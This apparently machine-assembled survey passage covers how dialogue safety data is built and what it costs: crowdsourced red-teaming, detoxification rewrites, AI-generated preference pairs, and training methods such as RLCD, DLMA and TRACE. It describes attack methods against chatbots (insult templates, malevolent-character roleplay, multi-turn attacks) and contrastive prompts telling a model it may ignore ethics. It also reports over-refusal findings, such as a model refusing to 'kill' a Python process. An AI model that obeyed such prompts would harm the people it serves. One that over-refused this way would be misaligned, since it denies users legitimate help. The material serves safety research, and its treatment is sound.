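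Paying for each attack can also encourage repetitive ones. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, analyzed 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models by 324 workers. About 50 workers produced around 80% of the attacks. Some used a template that asked for an insulting term for a group, changing the group and the term's first letter each time. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, earned more by finishing more conversations, whether or not the attacks were original.

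The workers also missed some weaknesses. Nobody asked the models to write malicious code, although the models had learned some Python. Anthropic's own staff found that a model would produce offensive text when asked to play a malevolent character, but the released data doesn't include this type of attack.

### Writing a safe reply that fits

Writing a safe reply for ProsocialDialog took several people. GPT-3 drafted the first three lines of each conversation: a troubling statement, a question about it and an answer. A worker then chose or wrote a rule of thumb and based a reply on it. Workers were told to show empathy and suggest something better to do. In one conversation, the speaker wants to set off a fire alarm as a prank, and the rule is that it is wrong to pull a fire alarm when there is no fire. After the worker replied, GPT-3 continued the conversation, and a worker wrote another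 reply.

Workers also corrected earlier lines as they went, changing an average of 1.1 lines per conversation in the first round and 1.7 in the second. Three people then read each finished conversation and reported anything incoherent, rude or accusatory. If even one of them reported a problem, the team had the conversation redone. The team had to redo 13.9% of conversations after the first check and 3.5% after the second.

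ParaDetox set workers the narrower task of making a sentence inoffensive while keeping its meaning. The team used a classifier to select 21,000 toxic sentences of 5 to 20 tokens and gave each one to three workers to rewrite. Other workers judged whether each rewrite kept the meaning and whether it was still offensive. The team paid for a rewrite only if it passed both checks.

About 60% of the sentences got an acceptable rewrite. Of the rest, some were meaningless or not toxic, and others were meant only to offend, such as "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?" Workers could decline to rewrite these sentences, but they were paid for declining one only if another worker also declined it.

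Unlike a ParaDetox paraphrase, a good dialogue reply may need to change the meaning of the bad one. In the driving-test example, a rewrite of "Ha, he sounds like a total idiot" that kept its meaning would still be unkind. The sympathetic reply responds to the context instead, so its author has to read the conversation and think of something useful to say. Matched pairs for dialogue therefore probably cost more than ParaDetox's pairs.

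Anthropic avoided the expense of having people write responses by asking workers only to choose between replies. But the conversation continued from the more harmful reply, so conversations tended to get worse. Anthropic's researchers believed this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and recommended that future projects continue with the better reply.

### Disagreement and checking

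Two common measures of agreement are Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss's kappa. Both equal 1 when people agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. Judgments about safety usually fall near the middle:

| What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue: whether a message is offensive | α = 0.53 |
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue: which types of offense it contains | α = 0.41 |
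| ProsocialDialog: whether a remark is casual, needs caution or needs human intervention | α = 0.49 |
| Anthropic: how successful an attack was, on a five-point scale | κ = 0.32 |
| Anthropic: whether an attack succeeded | κ = 0.49 |

Choosing between two replies is no easier. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their workers' choices only about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. This is hard partly because a single choice can combine several questions. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), which is related to PKU-SafeRLHF, workers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. PKU-SafeRLHF also includes separate rankings, but they require two judgments per pair instead of one.

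People agree more when the question is narrower and the judges know the subject. *MultiParaDetox* (Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko, 2024) extended ParaDetox to three more languages. Native speakers with relevant expertise judged whether samples of the finished pairs met the requirements, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.85 for Russian, 0.90 for Ukrainian and 0.67 for Spanish.

Expertise matters most for dangerous information. Ganguli and colleagues point out that a worker who asks for bomb-making instructions may be unable to tell whether the answer would work. Hiring specialists would help but cost more.

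Because one person's label is unreliable, most projects pay for several and need a rule for combining them. ParaDetox used three to five workers per check, gave more weight to those who usually agreed with others, and kept only labels with an estimated confidence above 90%. ProsocialDialog preserved disagreement by assigning different labels depending on how many workers voted for caution. But one vote for human intervention outweighed two against it, because missing an emergency could do serious harm. Anthropic used one worker per comparison and dropped comparisons where the worker had only the weakest preference. It checked workers by reading samples of their writing, assuming that people who write well also judge well.

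### What the published prices include

Logacheva and colleagues call writing such data from scratch expensive and laborious, but their ParaDetox dataset cost $811.55 in total, or about $0.07 per successfully rewritten sentence, including the checks. The abstract of *LLMs to Replace Crowdsourcing For Parallel Data Creation* also calls crowdsourcing costly, although its method builds on ParaDetox. Many papers on cheaper methods describe human data as expensive in their opening pages. This is often true, but readers can't calculate the savings without a figure.

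ParaDetox was cheap largely because the pay was low. Workers received $0.02 for a page of five rewrites. A worker who finished one rewrite every 20 seconds and had every one accepted would have earned $0.72 an hour. At $15 an hour, each rewrite would cost $0.083, about 20 times as much.

Dementieva and colleagues later paid higher prices, $0.15 per page of rewriting and $0.10 to $0.12 per page of checking, though their pages may not have been the same length as ParaDetox's. They list costs of $0.11 per sample for Russian, $0.18 for Ukrainian and $0.40 for Spanish, but dividing their total costs by the number of sentences rewritten gives about $0.10, $0.40 and $0.82. Spanish was probably the most expensive because the project was small and the source text contained more hate speech. Workers found an acceptable rewrite for fewer than half of the 720 Spanish sentences.

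ProsocialDialog has no published total cost, but its labels alone must have been expensive. Workers supplied 497,043 labels, each with a one-sentence reason. If each label and its reason took 30 seconds, they would have cost about $62,000 at $15 an hour, not including the cost of writing replies.

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic give the fullest account. They put the cost of the workers at $60,000 or more, about $1.50 per attack. Engineers' salaries and computing brought the total to at least ten times that, $600,000 or more. A free replacement for the workers would therefore have saved at most a tenth of the total, unless it also reduced the engineering work. The proportion would differ for a team that reused an existing interface and models.

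### The cost to workers

Workers who provoke chatbots often write abuse themselves. In Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, about two-thirds of the offensive messages came from the workers, and more than 42% of conversations contained at least three unsafe messages or probing questions from them. Abuse was also more effective than safe messages, drawing offensive replies about a third of the time, compared with 12.9%.

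Kim and colleagues had GPT-3 write the unethical lines in ProsocialDialog, partly because writing such text could harm people psychologically, a concern they based on studies of content moderators. This spared workers most of that writing, but they still had to read the conversations, some of which concern racism, violence or suicide.

Ganguli and colleagues detail several precautions that Anthropic took. The instructions warned workers about the content and encouraged them to choose subjects they could tolerate. People who reviewed other workers' attacks could preview a conversation and skip it, and they had a group chat with each other and the researchers. In an optional survey after ten tasks, the reviewers generally reported few negative emotions and more positive ones, and some said the work was fun.

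The survey is reassuring about this project but is limited evidence about such work in general. Anthropic employed the workers and ran the survey, people who disliked the work could leave before answering, and the survey did not follow them afterward. People who label abusive text full time and cannot choose what they see may also fare worse.

Pay varies widely between projects and countries:

| Project | Published pay | Comparison given |
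|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's attacks, Mechanical Turk | $7.50–$9.50 for five conversations | California's minimum wage of $15 an hour |
| Anthropic's attacks and reviews, Upwork | At least $20 an hour | – |
| ProsocialDialog | $15 an hour on average | – |
| *CrossNews-UA* | $0.26 per pair of articles | Ukraine's minimum wage of $1.12 an hour |

Anthropic says its payments on Mechanical Turk met or exceeded California's minimum wage because workers could finish at least two sets of five conversations an hour. Slower workers would have earned less. Hourly pay removes that risk. Anthropic paid by the hour on Upwork, where it also found it easier to get high-quality conversations, but workers on Mechanical Turk were much faster and produced about 80% of its data.

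*Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) reports some of the best working conditions among recent projects involving toxic text. People in Germany rewrote toxic sentences for €20 an hour, €7.65 above the minimum wage. People in Ethiopia earned $5.80 an hour for the same kind of work, which was less than a third of the German rate but, according to the paper, more than someone with a master's degree earns there. The work lasted about four months, with daily check-ins and no daily quotas, and people could pause whenever they wanted.

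### When old data can be reused

Safety data goes out of date as language, opinions and developers' policies change. Xu and colleagues warned in 2020 that developers would have to keep updating their data. Anthropic, for example, changed its instructions for *Constitutional AI* (2022), telling workers to prefer thoughtful harmless replies to evasive ones. Its researchers suspect that this change lowered the scores of an earlier model, whose training had rewarded evasion. Labels collected under the old instructions would still train a model to be evasive.

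Reuse saves the most money when a new project needs the same contexts. Khalatbari and colleagues tested their method on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue without paying anyone to provoke a chatbot. Another team took unsafe conversations from the same dataset and added replies in which the chatbot accepts criticism and recovers, so it had to pay only for the new replies.

Searching existing text for ready-made pairs has been less productive. Logacheva and colleagues searched a large paraphrase collection for toxic sentences that had neutral equivalents, but only about 1,400 pairs remained after workers checked the candidates. Paying for rewrites gave the team roughly nine times as many sentences.

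Existing conversations can also help without any new training. In *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023) gave OPT-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, ten conversations from ProsocialDialog as examples before the user's message. When the messages also came from ProsocialDialog, human judges found the replies written with examples more prosocial in 71% of comparisons and those written without them more prosocial in 9%. The rest were ties. On DiaSafety, a different set of provocations, the examples helped less (57% against 14%), and choosing examples similar to the new message was not clearly better than choosing them at random.

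Translation works poorly. Dementieva and colleagues trained one set of models on a machine translation of ParaDetox and another on newly collected rewrites. Here is how often a classifier rated the models' rewrites of toxic sentences as non-toxic:

| Language | Translated English data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 45% | 77% |
| Ukrainian | 51% | 76% |
| Spanish | 41% | 58% |

The new Spanish data covered only 337 toxic sentences and cost $278, but it was more useful for removing toxicity than the much larger translated dataset. Insults and the subjects people argue about differ between languages, so a translated dataset leaves many of them out.

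A dataset can also suit one model better than another. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train six models on contexts from PKU-SafeRLHF. In one version, the better response was the one people had preferred in the original dataset, and the worse one came from the model being trained. The resulting models were easier to attack than models trained only on their own responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reused responses differ in style from the model's own, so the model can learn to tell them apart without learning what makes a response safe.

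## Can a model write the pairs itself?

A language model can write both responses in a pair and judge which is better, for a small fraction of what people charge. Developers have the model rank several of its own responses, prompt it for a good response and a bad one, have it revise a bad response, or train a second model to write bad ones.

The main risk is that the two responses in a pair differ in ways unrelated to safety. In a comparison across six models, training on pairs made from each model's own ranked responses produced safer models than training on human-labeled pairs. Training on pairs that combined GPT-4o's answers with the model's own made the models much easier to attack.

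### What an AI label costs

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that an AI preference label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67. The human figure is based on 304 words of reading at Google Cloud's rate of $0.11 per 50 words. The estimate leaves out the cost of training human labelers, hiring experts and setting up the AI labeling.

*HRLAIF* (2024) reports a much larger gap. Ranking nine responses to one prompt cost ¥0.32 with GPT-3.5 and about ¥150 with human labelers, three per pair. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, since updated) reports that by 2026 a human preference label cost $1 or more, sometimes over $10, and an AI label cost less than $0.01.

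The savings depend on what human work the AI replaces. The 2023 price of $0.06 is only slightly below the earlier estimate of $0.083 for a 20-second human judgment, though 20 seconds is too short to read 304 words.

Cheap labels can also be wrong. In *HRLAIF*, GPT-3.5's basic labels were correct for only 55.55% of mathematics problems, close to chance. A multi-stage procedure raised this to 80.0% and cost only ¥0.35 per prompt. The textbook describes AI preferences as low in noise but high in bias, meaning that an AI judge is consistent but may repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

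### Ranking several responses

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese models, describes a typical procedure for safety data:

1. The model writes several responses to each request.
2. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, gives each response a safety score from 1 to 5.
3. The highest-scoring response becomes the better half of the pair and the lowest-scoring one the worse half. If responses tie for lowest, the team uses up to two of them.
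4. The team discards a pair if one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model does not simply learn to prefer a certain length.

Ranking alone produces preference pairs, not matched pairs. If every response to a request is a refusal, the pair will contain two refusals. Pairs like this made Razin and colleagues' models refuse less often. The LLM-jp team reduced this risk by choosing pairs with large differences in score.

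A weak judge makes the problem worse, because responses to the same prompt are often about equally good or bad. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user wants to spread an insulting claim about somebody. Both of the model's responses helped the user, but the judge gave one a 58% chance of being better. Training would then treat that guess as a real preference.

### Prompting for a good and a bad reply

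RLCD avoids the guess by making the two responses different from the start. It makes two copies of a conversation and adds a few words in parentheses beside the assistant's name, describing the coming reply as harmless in one copy and harmful in the other. The model completes both, and the reply to the "harmless" prompt is automatically labeled the better one. In the example of the insulting claim, the reply to the "harmless" prompt called it a bad idea, and the reply to the "harmful" prompt encouraged the user to go ahead.

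The two prompts should have almost the same wording, so that the replies differ in little besides harmfulness. Yang and colleagues wrote 16 pairs of phrases for harmlessness and applied them to about 40,000 conversations. They trained a preference model on the resulting pairs of replies, then used it to train LLaMA-7B with reinforcement learning.

People compared the RLCD model with three alternatives: the original LLaMA-7B, a model trained on ranked samples, and a model trained only to imitate replies to the positive prompts. Each comparison gives RLCD's score first. The two scores add up to nine, so 4.5 is a tie.

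| RLCD compared with | Harmlessness, pairs from 7B model | Helpfulness, pairs from 7B model | Harmlessness, pairs from 30B model | Helpfulness, pairs from 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaMA-7B | 5.44–3.56 | 5.30–3.70 | 5.59–3.41 | 5.45–3.55 |
| Ranked samples | 5.62–3.38 | 4.64–4.36 | 4.71–4.29 | 4.50–4.50 |
| Good replies only | 4.51–4.49 | 4.69–4.31 | 4.80–4.20 | 4.88–4.12 |

RLCD's lead over ranking was large when a 7-billion-parameter model produced the training data and much smaller with a 30-billion-parameter model, probably because the larger model was better at judging replies. The lead may therefore have shrunk further as models have become better judges. With pairs from the smaller model, adding the harmful replies barely improved harmlessness over training on the good replies alone.

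A prompt doesn't guarantee the reply it asks for. A model told to be harmful may still refuse, and one told to be harmless may still do damage. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, added a check that needs no separate judge. Their positive prompt tells the model that it follows strict ethical guidelines, and their negative prompt tells it that it can produce any content regardless of ethics. After the model has written a reply a₁ to the positive prompt p₊ and a reply a₂ to the negative prompt p₋, they calculate

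R = log [p(a₁ | p₊, x) / p(a₁ | p₋, x)] − log [p(a₂ | p₊, x) / p(a₂ | p₋, x)]

In the driving-test example, suppose the sympathetic reply has a log-probability of −20 under the positive prompt and −26 under the negative one, and the insult has −30 and −22. The difference is 6 for the sympathetic reply and −8 for the insult, so R is 6 − (−8) = 14. A high score means each reply fits its own prompt much better than the other prompt. If both replies were polite, the two differences would be similar and R would be near zero.

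The method, called DLMA, then trains the model with a version of DPO that limits R to a fixed range and subtracts a multiple of it from the gap between the two responses. The required gap is therefore wider for pairs with a clear difference and narrower for doubtful pairs.

The score works only on the model's own writing. The table shows how often two methods of judging with Llama2-7B agreed with people about which response was better:

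| Responses | Asking the model which is better | Comparing probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 56.8% | 79.4% |
| Already in PKU-SafeRLHF | 52.2% | 51.0% |

A developer could not use this score to clean up an existing dataset, since on other people's text it does no better than chance.

When GPT-4 judged replies to contexts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the DLMA version of Llama2-7B won 43% of comparisons with an RLCD version and lost 25%. Most of the benefit came from the contrasting prompts. The full method beat a version that used the same prompt for both replies by 53% to 24%, and a version without the score by 30% to 17%.

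DLMA also beat DPO trained on the human-labeled pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, by 45% to 34%, and roughly tied with reinforcement learning on the same data (40% to 38%). The human-labeled responses came from other models, so the comparison changed both who wrote the responses and who judged them. The result therefore doesn't show that the model's labels were better than people's.

### Revising a bad reply

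Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* started with the bad reply. The researchers gave a helpful but not yet harmless model a request designed to draw out a harmful reply. They then showed the model its reply and a written principle, and asked it to point out what was harmful and rewrite the reply. They could repeat the critique and rewrite with other principles.

In the driving-test example, the critique of the insult might be that the reply mocks him, and the revision might ask how he is feeling. The two versions form a matched pair, and they are likely to be similar in subject and style because one is a revision of the other. At this stage, however, Anthropic fine-tuned a model on only the revised replies, not the pairs. Its preference pairs came from a second stage, in which the model wrote two replies to a request and an AI judge chose between them according to a principle.

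That second stage made AI feedback popular, and the textbook credits the paper with starting the field. Liu and colleagues point out that revision is harder for a model than ranking, because the model has to first recognize the fault, here the insult, and then write something better.

### Training a model to write bad replies

A model that already behaves well may not write enough bad replies, even when prompted to. Das and Srihari (2024), in *Improving Dialog Safety using Socially Aware Contrastive Learning*, trained a separate model to write them. They had found that chatbots trained on ProsocialDialog still made mistakes in subtler situations. When a user planned to keep an extra $20 that a clerk had accidentally given them, one of these chatbots called this a good idea and then praised honesty.

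Their method has five steps:

1. **Write bad replies.** They fine-tuned T5, a small language model, on the most antisocial replies in the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of chatbot replies annotated with moral rules. Given a context and a rule such as "It's good to be honest", it writes replies that behave badly.
2. **Select the most antisocial ones.** They took 100 remarks from ProsocialDialog that needed human intervention and sorted them into five or eight clusters. They kept the generated replies whose internal representations were, on average, most similar to these clusters.
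3. **Add other candidates.** These include replies from the model in training. For casual conversation, they also include replies taken from other contexts.
4. **Rank the candidates.** Each candidate's score is its word overlap with the reference reply, multiplied by a classifier's estimate of the probability that it is socially acceptable.
5. **Train on pairs of candidates.** The model learns to represent the better reply in each pair as closer to the context.

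The multiplication in step 4 matters because an antisocial reply can share many words with a good one. A candidate with an overlap of 0.3 and a 20% chance of being acceptable scores 0.06, while one with an overlap of 0.1 and a 90% chance scores 0.09.

Step 5 uses a triplet loss, which compares three vectors. H represents the context, and the other two represent the worse and the better reply:

L = max(0, cos(H, worse) − cos(H, better) + τ)

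The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. With τ = 0.1, if the worse reply has a similarity of 0.6 to the context and the better one has 0.5, the loss is 0.2. The loss reaches zero when the better reply's similarity is 0.1 higher than the worse one's. Das and Srihari write that the first reply in the formula has the higher rank, but the loss works as they intend only if "higher rank" means the worse reply.

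The training adds this loss, summed over all pairs, to the usual cross-entropy on the reference reply. The triplet loss changes how the model represents replies, whereas DPO directly makes the bad reply less likely. The method uses those representations again when generating a reply. The chatbot drafts several candidates and chooses one based on their likelihood, their similarity to the context and the classifier's rating.

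Das and Srihari trained a T5 model with 220 million parameters, first on ProsocialDialog and then on casual conversations. The table gives results on EmpatheticDialogues, a set of conversations about emotional situations. A classifier labeled some replies as needing human intervention and others as needing caution, with three labels for how certain the need for caution was. The last column gives the total for all four labels.

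| Version | Needs intervention | Any concern |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on both datasets | 6.5% | 34.9% |
| DExperts | 2.6% | 32.4% |
| Full method | 0.9% | 13.7% |
| Without the generated bad replies | 4.9% | 22.5% |
| Without rules of thumb | 1.8% | 15.4% |
| Without the classifier in the training ranking | 1.6% | 15.2% |
| Without the first stage, and with a different contrastive loss | 1.7% | 17.3% |

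DExperts steers the chatbot with two helper models, one trained on good replies and one on bad. Removing the generated bad replies hurt results far more than any other change. The remaining bad examples came from the chatbot itself and from other contexts, and most were probably too harmless or irrelevant to teach it much about safety.

The method helped less with deliberately troubling contexts. On ProsocialDialog, 21.2% of replies still needed intervention, compared with 33.1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

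The exact percentages are uncertain because the classifier agreed only moderately with a human annotator (kappa of 0.48 to 0.67, depending on which chatbot wrote the replies). The classifier's errors could easily explain the difference between 0.9% and 1.6%. The classifier that helped choose replies was also trained on ProsocialDialog, so it may have missed the same problems as the scoring classifier. The "needs intervention" label was designed for situations such as medical emergencies and self-harm, which makes it an awkward measure of whether a chatbot's reply is rude.

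Human judges did find an improvement. They compared the full method with a BlenderBot model over ten times larger, trained on ProsocialDialog. Across 200 contexts, they rated the full method's reply more prosocial 40.4% of the time and BlenderBot's 17.0% of the time. When the smaller model was trained without the first stage and the new loss, it lost to BlenderBot, 19.9% to 31.8%. No human test isolated the effect of the generated bad replies.

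### Whose responses make the safest model?

Wang and colleagues compared seven sources of pairs while keeping the training method the same. They fine-tuned six open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, each on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, and then used DPO on pairs for the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. They gave each resulting model 100 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

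| Better response | Worse response | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own, ranked best | Model's own, ranked worst | 16% | 14.3% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | 30% | 22.2% |
| Existing response that people preferred | Existing response that people rejected | 27% | 25.7% |
| Best from the six small models | Worst from the six small models | 26% | 28.3% |
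| GPT-4o's | Model's own, unranked | 56% | 53.8% |
| A larger open model's | Model's own, unranked | 50% | 54.8% |
| Existing response that people preferred | Model's own, unranked | 64% | 56.5% |

A reward model ranked the responses in the first, second and fourth rows. All six models had the lowest attack success rate when trained on their own ranked responses. The team repeated the experiment with prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data and reached the same conclusion.

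General tests would not have revealed the difference. Whichever of these methods the team used to build pairs from ordinary requests, Llama-3.1-8B averaged between 56% and 58% on five tests of knowledge and reasoning.

Wang and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the models were learning to recognize style rather than safety. When GPT-4o wrote the better response in each pair, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps, but it fell slowly when the model wrote both responses. They also trained a simple linear classifier to tell better responses from worse ones. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, but in the self-generated pairs, its scores for better and worse responses overlapped. Across all the datasets, attack success was lowest when the two responses in a pair were moderately easy to tell apart.

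Neither result proves that style is the cause. A refusal and a set of instructions for making a bomb are also easy to tell apart, and the classifier can't show whether it is using style or safety. The team therefore tried to remove particular differences from the pairs that set existing human-preferred responses against the model's own:

| Change to the pairs | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
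| Similar average lengths | 49% |
| Formatting marks removed | 60% |
| Equal relevance to the prompt, as rated by GPT-4 | 53% |

The starting figure matches the one for Llama-2-7B. None of the changes helped much, so if the model was taking a shortcut, it was using some other feature or a combination of several.

Another possible explanation is that some of the bad responses weren't bad. In the three worst rows of the comparison, the model's own response automatically became the bad half, and nobody checked it. These models had already been trained on safety examples, so some of their responses were probably proper refusals, which DPO would then have made less likely. Average attack success was between 54% and 57% where nobody checked the bad half, and between 14% and 28% where a reward model or a person chose both halves, even when other models had written the responses. The experiment can't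 separate the effect of unchecked responses from that of a difference in style, but it gives little reason to avoid a stronger model's answers if a person or reward model checks both halves.

The lead of self-generated pairs over human-labeled ones is smaller, and less certain for any one model. For Llama-3.1-8B, it is 11 of 100 requests. The advantage of self-generated pairs also depends on how attacks are judged. Wang and colleagues report a second measure, which counts an attack as successful if the response contains no standard refusal phrase. By that measure, pairs from the pool of 11 models did as well as self-generated pairs or better for every model. For one Mistral model, attacks succeeded 12% of the time with the pooled pairs and 68% with the self-generated ones. The second measure is cruder, since a model can refuse in its own words, but the two measures disagree enough to call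 for human judges, and the study had none. It also didn't check whether the safest models refused harmless requests.

### Self-generated pairs in practice

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after comparing two ways of getting the good half of a safety pair. The first paired the model's own bad response with a human-written refusal from a curated collection. In the second, a special instruction led the model to write the refusal itself, as in contrastive prompting. The team adopted the second method.

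Self-generated pairs do not always work. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a paper on a small model for Brazilian Portuguese, reports three attempts to use DPO to stop the model from complying with harmful requests. One used pairs from an existing dataset and another used pairs the model had written. None changed the model's behavior, even though the training figures looked good. The paper concludes that a small dataset may not overcome a strong habit of complying, and recommends checking what a model writes instead of trusting the gap measured in training.

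The choice of pairs may matter more than their number. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), DPO on 5,406 filtered contrastive pairs gave better results for Llama-3.1-8B than DPO on a larger set of the original preferences.

### Pairing strong models with weak ones

A developer can avoid judging each pair by assuming that a larger model's answer is better than a smaller one's. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tested this with 264,806 pairs, using a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters for the better responses and one with 1.5 billion for the worse. In a sample the researchers read, the larger model's answers were more often correct on mathematics and code and more detailed on questions of fact, which are useful differences but have little to do with safety.

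*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, adopted the method. Its authors found that training the model to imitate Qwen3-32B no longer helped, and could even hurt. The same answers became useful again when they paired them with much worse ones. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the preference data contained:

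- 125,000 pairs of answers from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B
- 125,000 pairs chosen by a GPT judge
- 10,000 pairs from longer conversations

Outside measurements suggest that this stage made the models somewhat less safe. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter versions after each stage of training. In the branch for ordinary assistants, fine-tuning on example answers cut the rate of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench from 39.0% in the base model to 3.0%. DPO then raised the rate, and after reinforcement learning it was 3.9%. On a second test, AILuminate, the rate was 4.8% after fine-tuning and 9.8% after reinforcement learning. DPO also raised the rate in the branch for reasoning models.

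These tests compare finished models from each stage, so they can't show which part of the preference data was responsible. The sycophancy study comes closer to showing this, though for a different fault. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO, and training only on the strong-and-weak pairs led to more sycophancy than training only on the GPT-judged pairs. A large model's answers can differ from a small one's in many ways, and DPO rewards all of these differences, including some the developer never intended to teach.

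### Pairs built from stock refusals

Refusals are the easiest good responses to produce, since a few templates can answer any request. In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) paired each of 9,000 harmless prompts with a helpful answer and one of 12 template refusals, such as "I cannot help with that." The model learns to produce both responses, and a switch inside it determines which one it gives. They call this contrastive training, although it doesn't penalize either response.

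When the researchers set the switch by hand, it worked almost perfectly. When the model's own classifier set it, the model refused 99.5% of harmful requests on XSTest but helped with only about 32% of harmless ones, down from 94.8% before training. For example, it refused a request about how to "kill" a Python process. As with BlenderBot's canned responses, the model learned to refuse much more easily than it learned when to refuse.

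*TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used only 400 pairs, each with a safe and a rejected response to the same harmful request. The data were fairly crude, since the 400 safe responses included only 222 distinct refusals, with a median length of 14 words, and 21 of the rejected responses were empty. Penalizing an empty response can't teach a model which words are harmful, though it can discourage the model from saying nothing.

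The aim was to make the model resist attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, although each training example had only one turn. Averaged over seven such attacks, the success rate against Llama-3.1-8B was about 60% before training, 58.9% after ordinary DPO on the pairs, and 27.1% after TRACE on the same pairs.

TRACE gets more from each pair by treating its tokens differently. For the safe response, it compares two frozen models: the original, and a copy from which someone has removed the tendency to refuse. The advantage rⱼ of token j is its log-probability under the first model minus its log-probability under the second. Each token also receives credit for what follows:

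Gⱼ = rⱼ + 0.5 · Gⱼ₊₁

If "I", "cannot" and "help" have advantages of 0.2, 2 and 0, their credits are 1.2, 2 and 0. "I" gets high credit because it leads to "cannot". Training puts more weight on tokens with high credit, so it concentrates on where the refusal begins.

For the rejected response, TRACE selects up to ten tokens whose probability has risen most, or fallen least, since training began. At each one, it builds a target from the rejected token and the model's ten most likely alternatives, then trains the model away from that target. It includes the alternatives because they may be harmful too, whereas Cringe relies on them being good enough to serve as replacements.

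The two methods differ less in practice than this suggests. An adjustment to the logits lowers the alternatives only if they and the rejected token together have less than half of the total probability. In the earlier example, "idiot", "beginner" and "moron" have all of the probability, so TRACE would lower "idiot" and raise the other two in proportion to their probabilities, much as unlikelihood training does.

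Most of the improvement came from the safe responses. Adding only the token weights to DPO cut average attack success from 58.9% to 41.3%. Removing the weights from TRACE raised attack success from 27.1% to 50.4%, while removing the special treatment of rejected responses raised it to 34.9%. These results are consistent with the poor quality of the rejected responses, though the team did not test whether better ones would have helped more.

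TRACE had the lowest attack success rate of the eight training methods in all 35 combinations of five models and seven attacks. But after TRACE training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 17.2% of safe requests on XSTest, compared with 5.5% before training and 10.2% after DPO. A milder setting lowered this to 12.2% and still held average attack success to 31.3%. The team chose its settings for Llama-3.1-8B using the same tests it reported, so that model's results may look somewhat better than they should. The other four models used similar settings and also improved, but one persistent attack, X-Teaming, still succeeded 54% of the time on average.

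## What happens when the good or the bad half is missing?

Training on only good or only bad responses usually works less well than training on both. When one kind is missing, a model can often write a substitute, so people don't have to supply it. The good and bad responses can also come from different conversations.

A substitute for the missing half still has to contain some information about safety. One method learns from bad responses and alternatives that the model writes itself. The method lost nearly all of its benefit when the model wrote those alternatives without instructions to behave well. It is less clear whether unpaired responses can fully replace matched pairs. In the closest comparison on safety data, a method that ignored the pairing let through many more unfamiliar harmful requests than DPO, although poorly chosen settings may have contributed.

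| What the developer has | Method | What fills the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad responses to different contexts | LOT | Predictions from a safe and a toxic helper model |
| Good and bad responses to different contexts | KTO | An average over other responses |
| Only bad responses | Distributional Dispreference Optimization | The model's own responses |
| Only good responses | Fine-tuning, or examples in the prompt | Nothing |
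| No labels | TEMP | The most common replies in similar contexts |

### Two helper models instead of pairs

Khalatbari and colleagues call their method LOT, for "Learn nOT to". They fine-tune one helper model on safe dialogue and another on toxic dialogue, freeze both, and train the main model to predict tokens more like the first and less like the second. The loss is

L = ξ · cross-entropy − γ · JS(p, p_toxic) + λ · JS(p, p_safe)

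where p is the main model's next-token distribution and ξ, γ and λ are weights. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how different two distributions are:

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p · log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q · log₂(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common. Because it can't exceed 1, the reward for moving away from the toxic helper is limited, unlike in the negative training of He and Glass.

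The table applies the two JS terms to the last word of "Ha, he sounds like a total idiot", with invented predictions for the helpers:

| | "idiot" | "beginner" | "moron" | JS from toxic helper | JS from safe helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic helper | 60% | 10% | 30% | – | – |
| Safe helper | 5% | 90% | 5% | – | – |
| Main model before training | 67% | 24% | 9% | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Main model after training | 20% | 75% | 5% | 0.35 | 0.04 |

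With γ and λ set to 1, the two terms contribute 0.38 − 0.07 = 0.31 to the loss before training and 0.04 − 0.35 = −0.31 afterward. "Moron" becomes less likely even though it isn't in the training sentence, because the toxic helper gives it a high probability and the safe helper does not. Cringe and unlikelihood training can both make "moron" more likely in the same position. LOT's advantage here depends on the helpers having learned which words are insults.

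Khalatbari and colleagues tested LOT on a small version of BlenderBot, using the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. They also removed each of the two JS terms in turn, which makes the results a useful test of what each half adds:

| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.130 | 14.8 |
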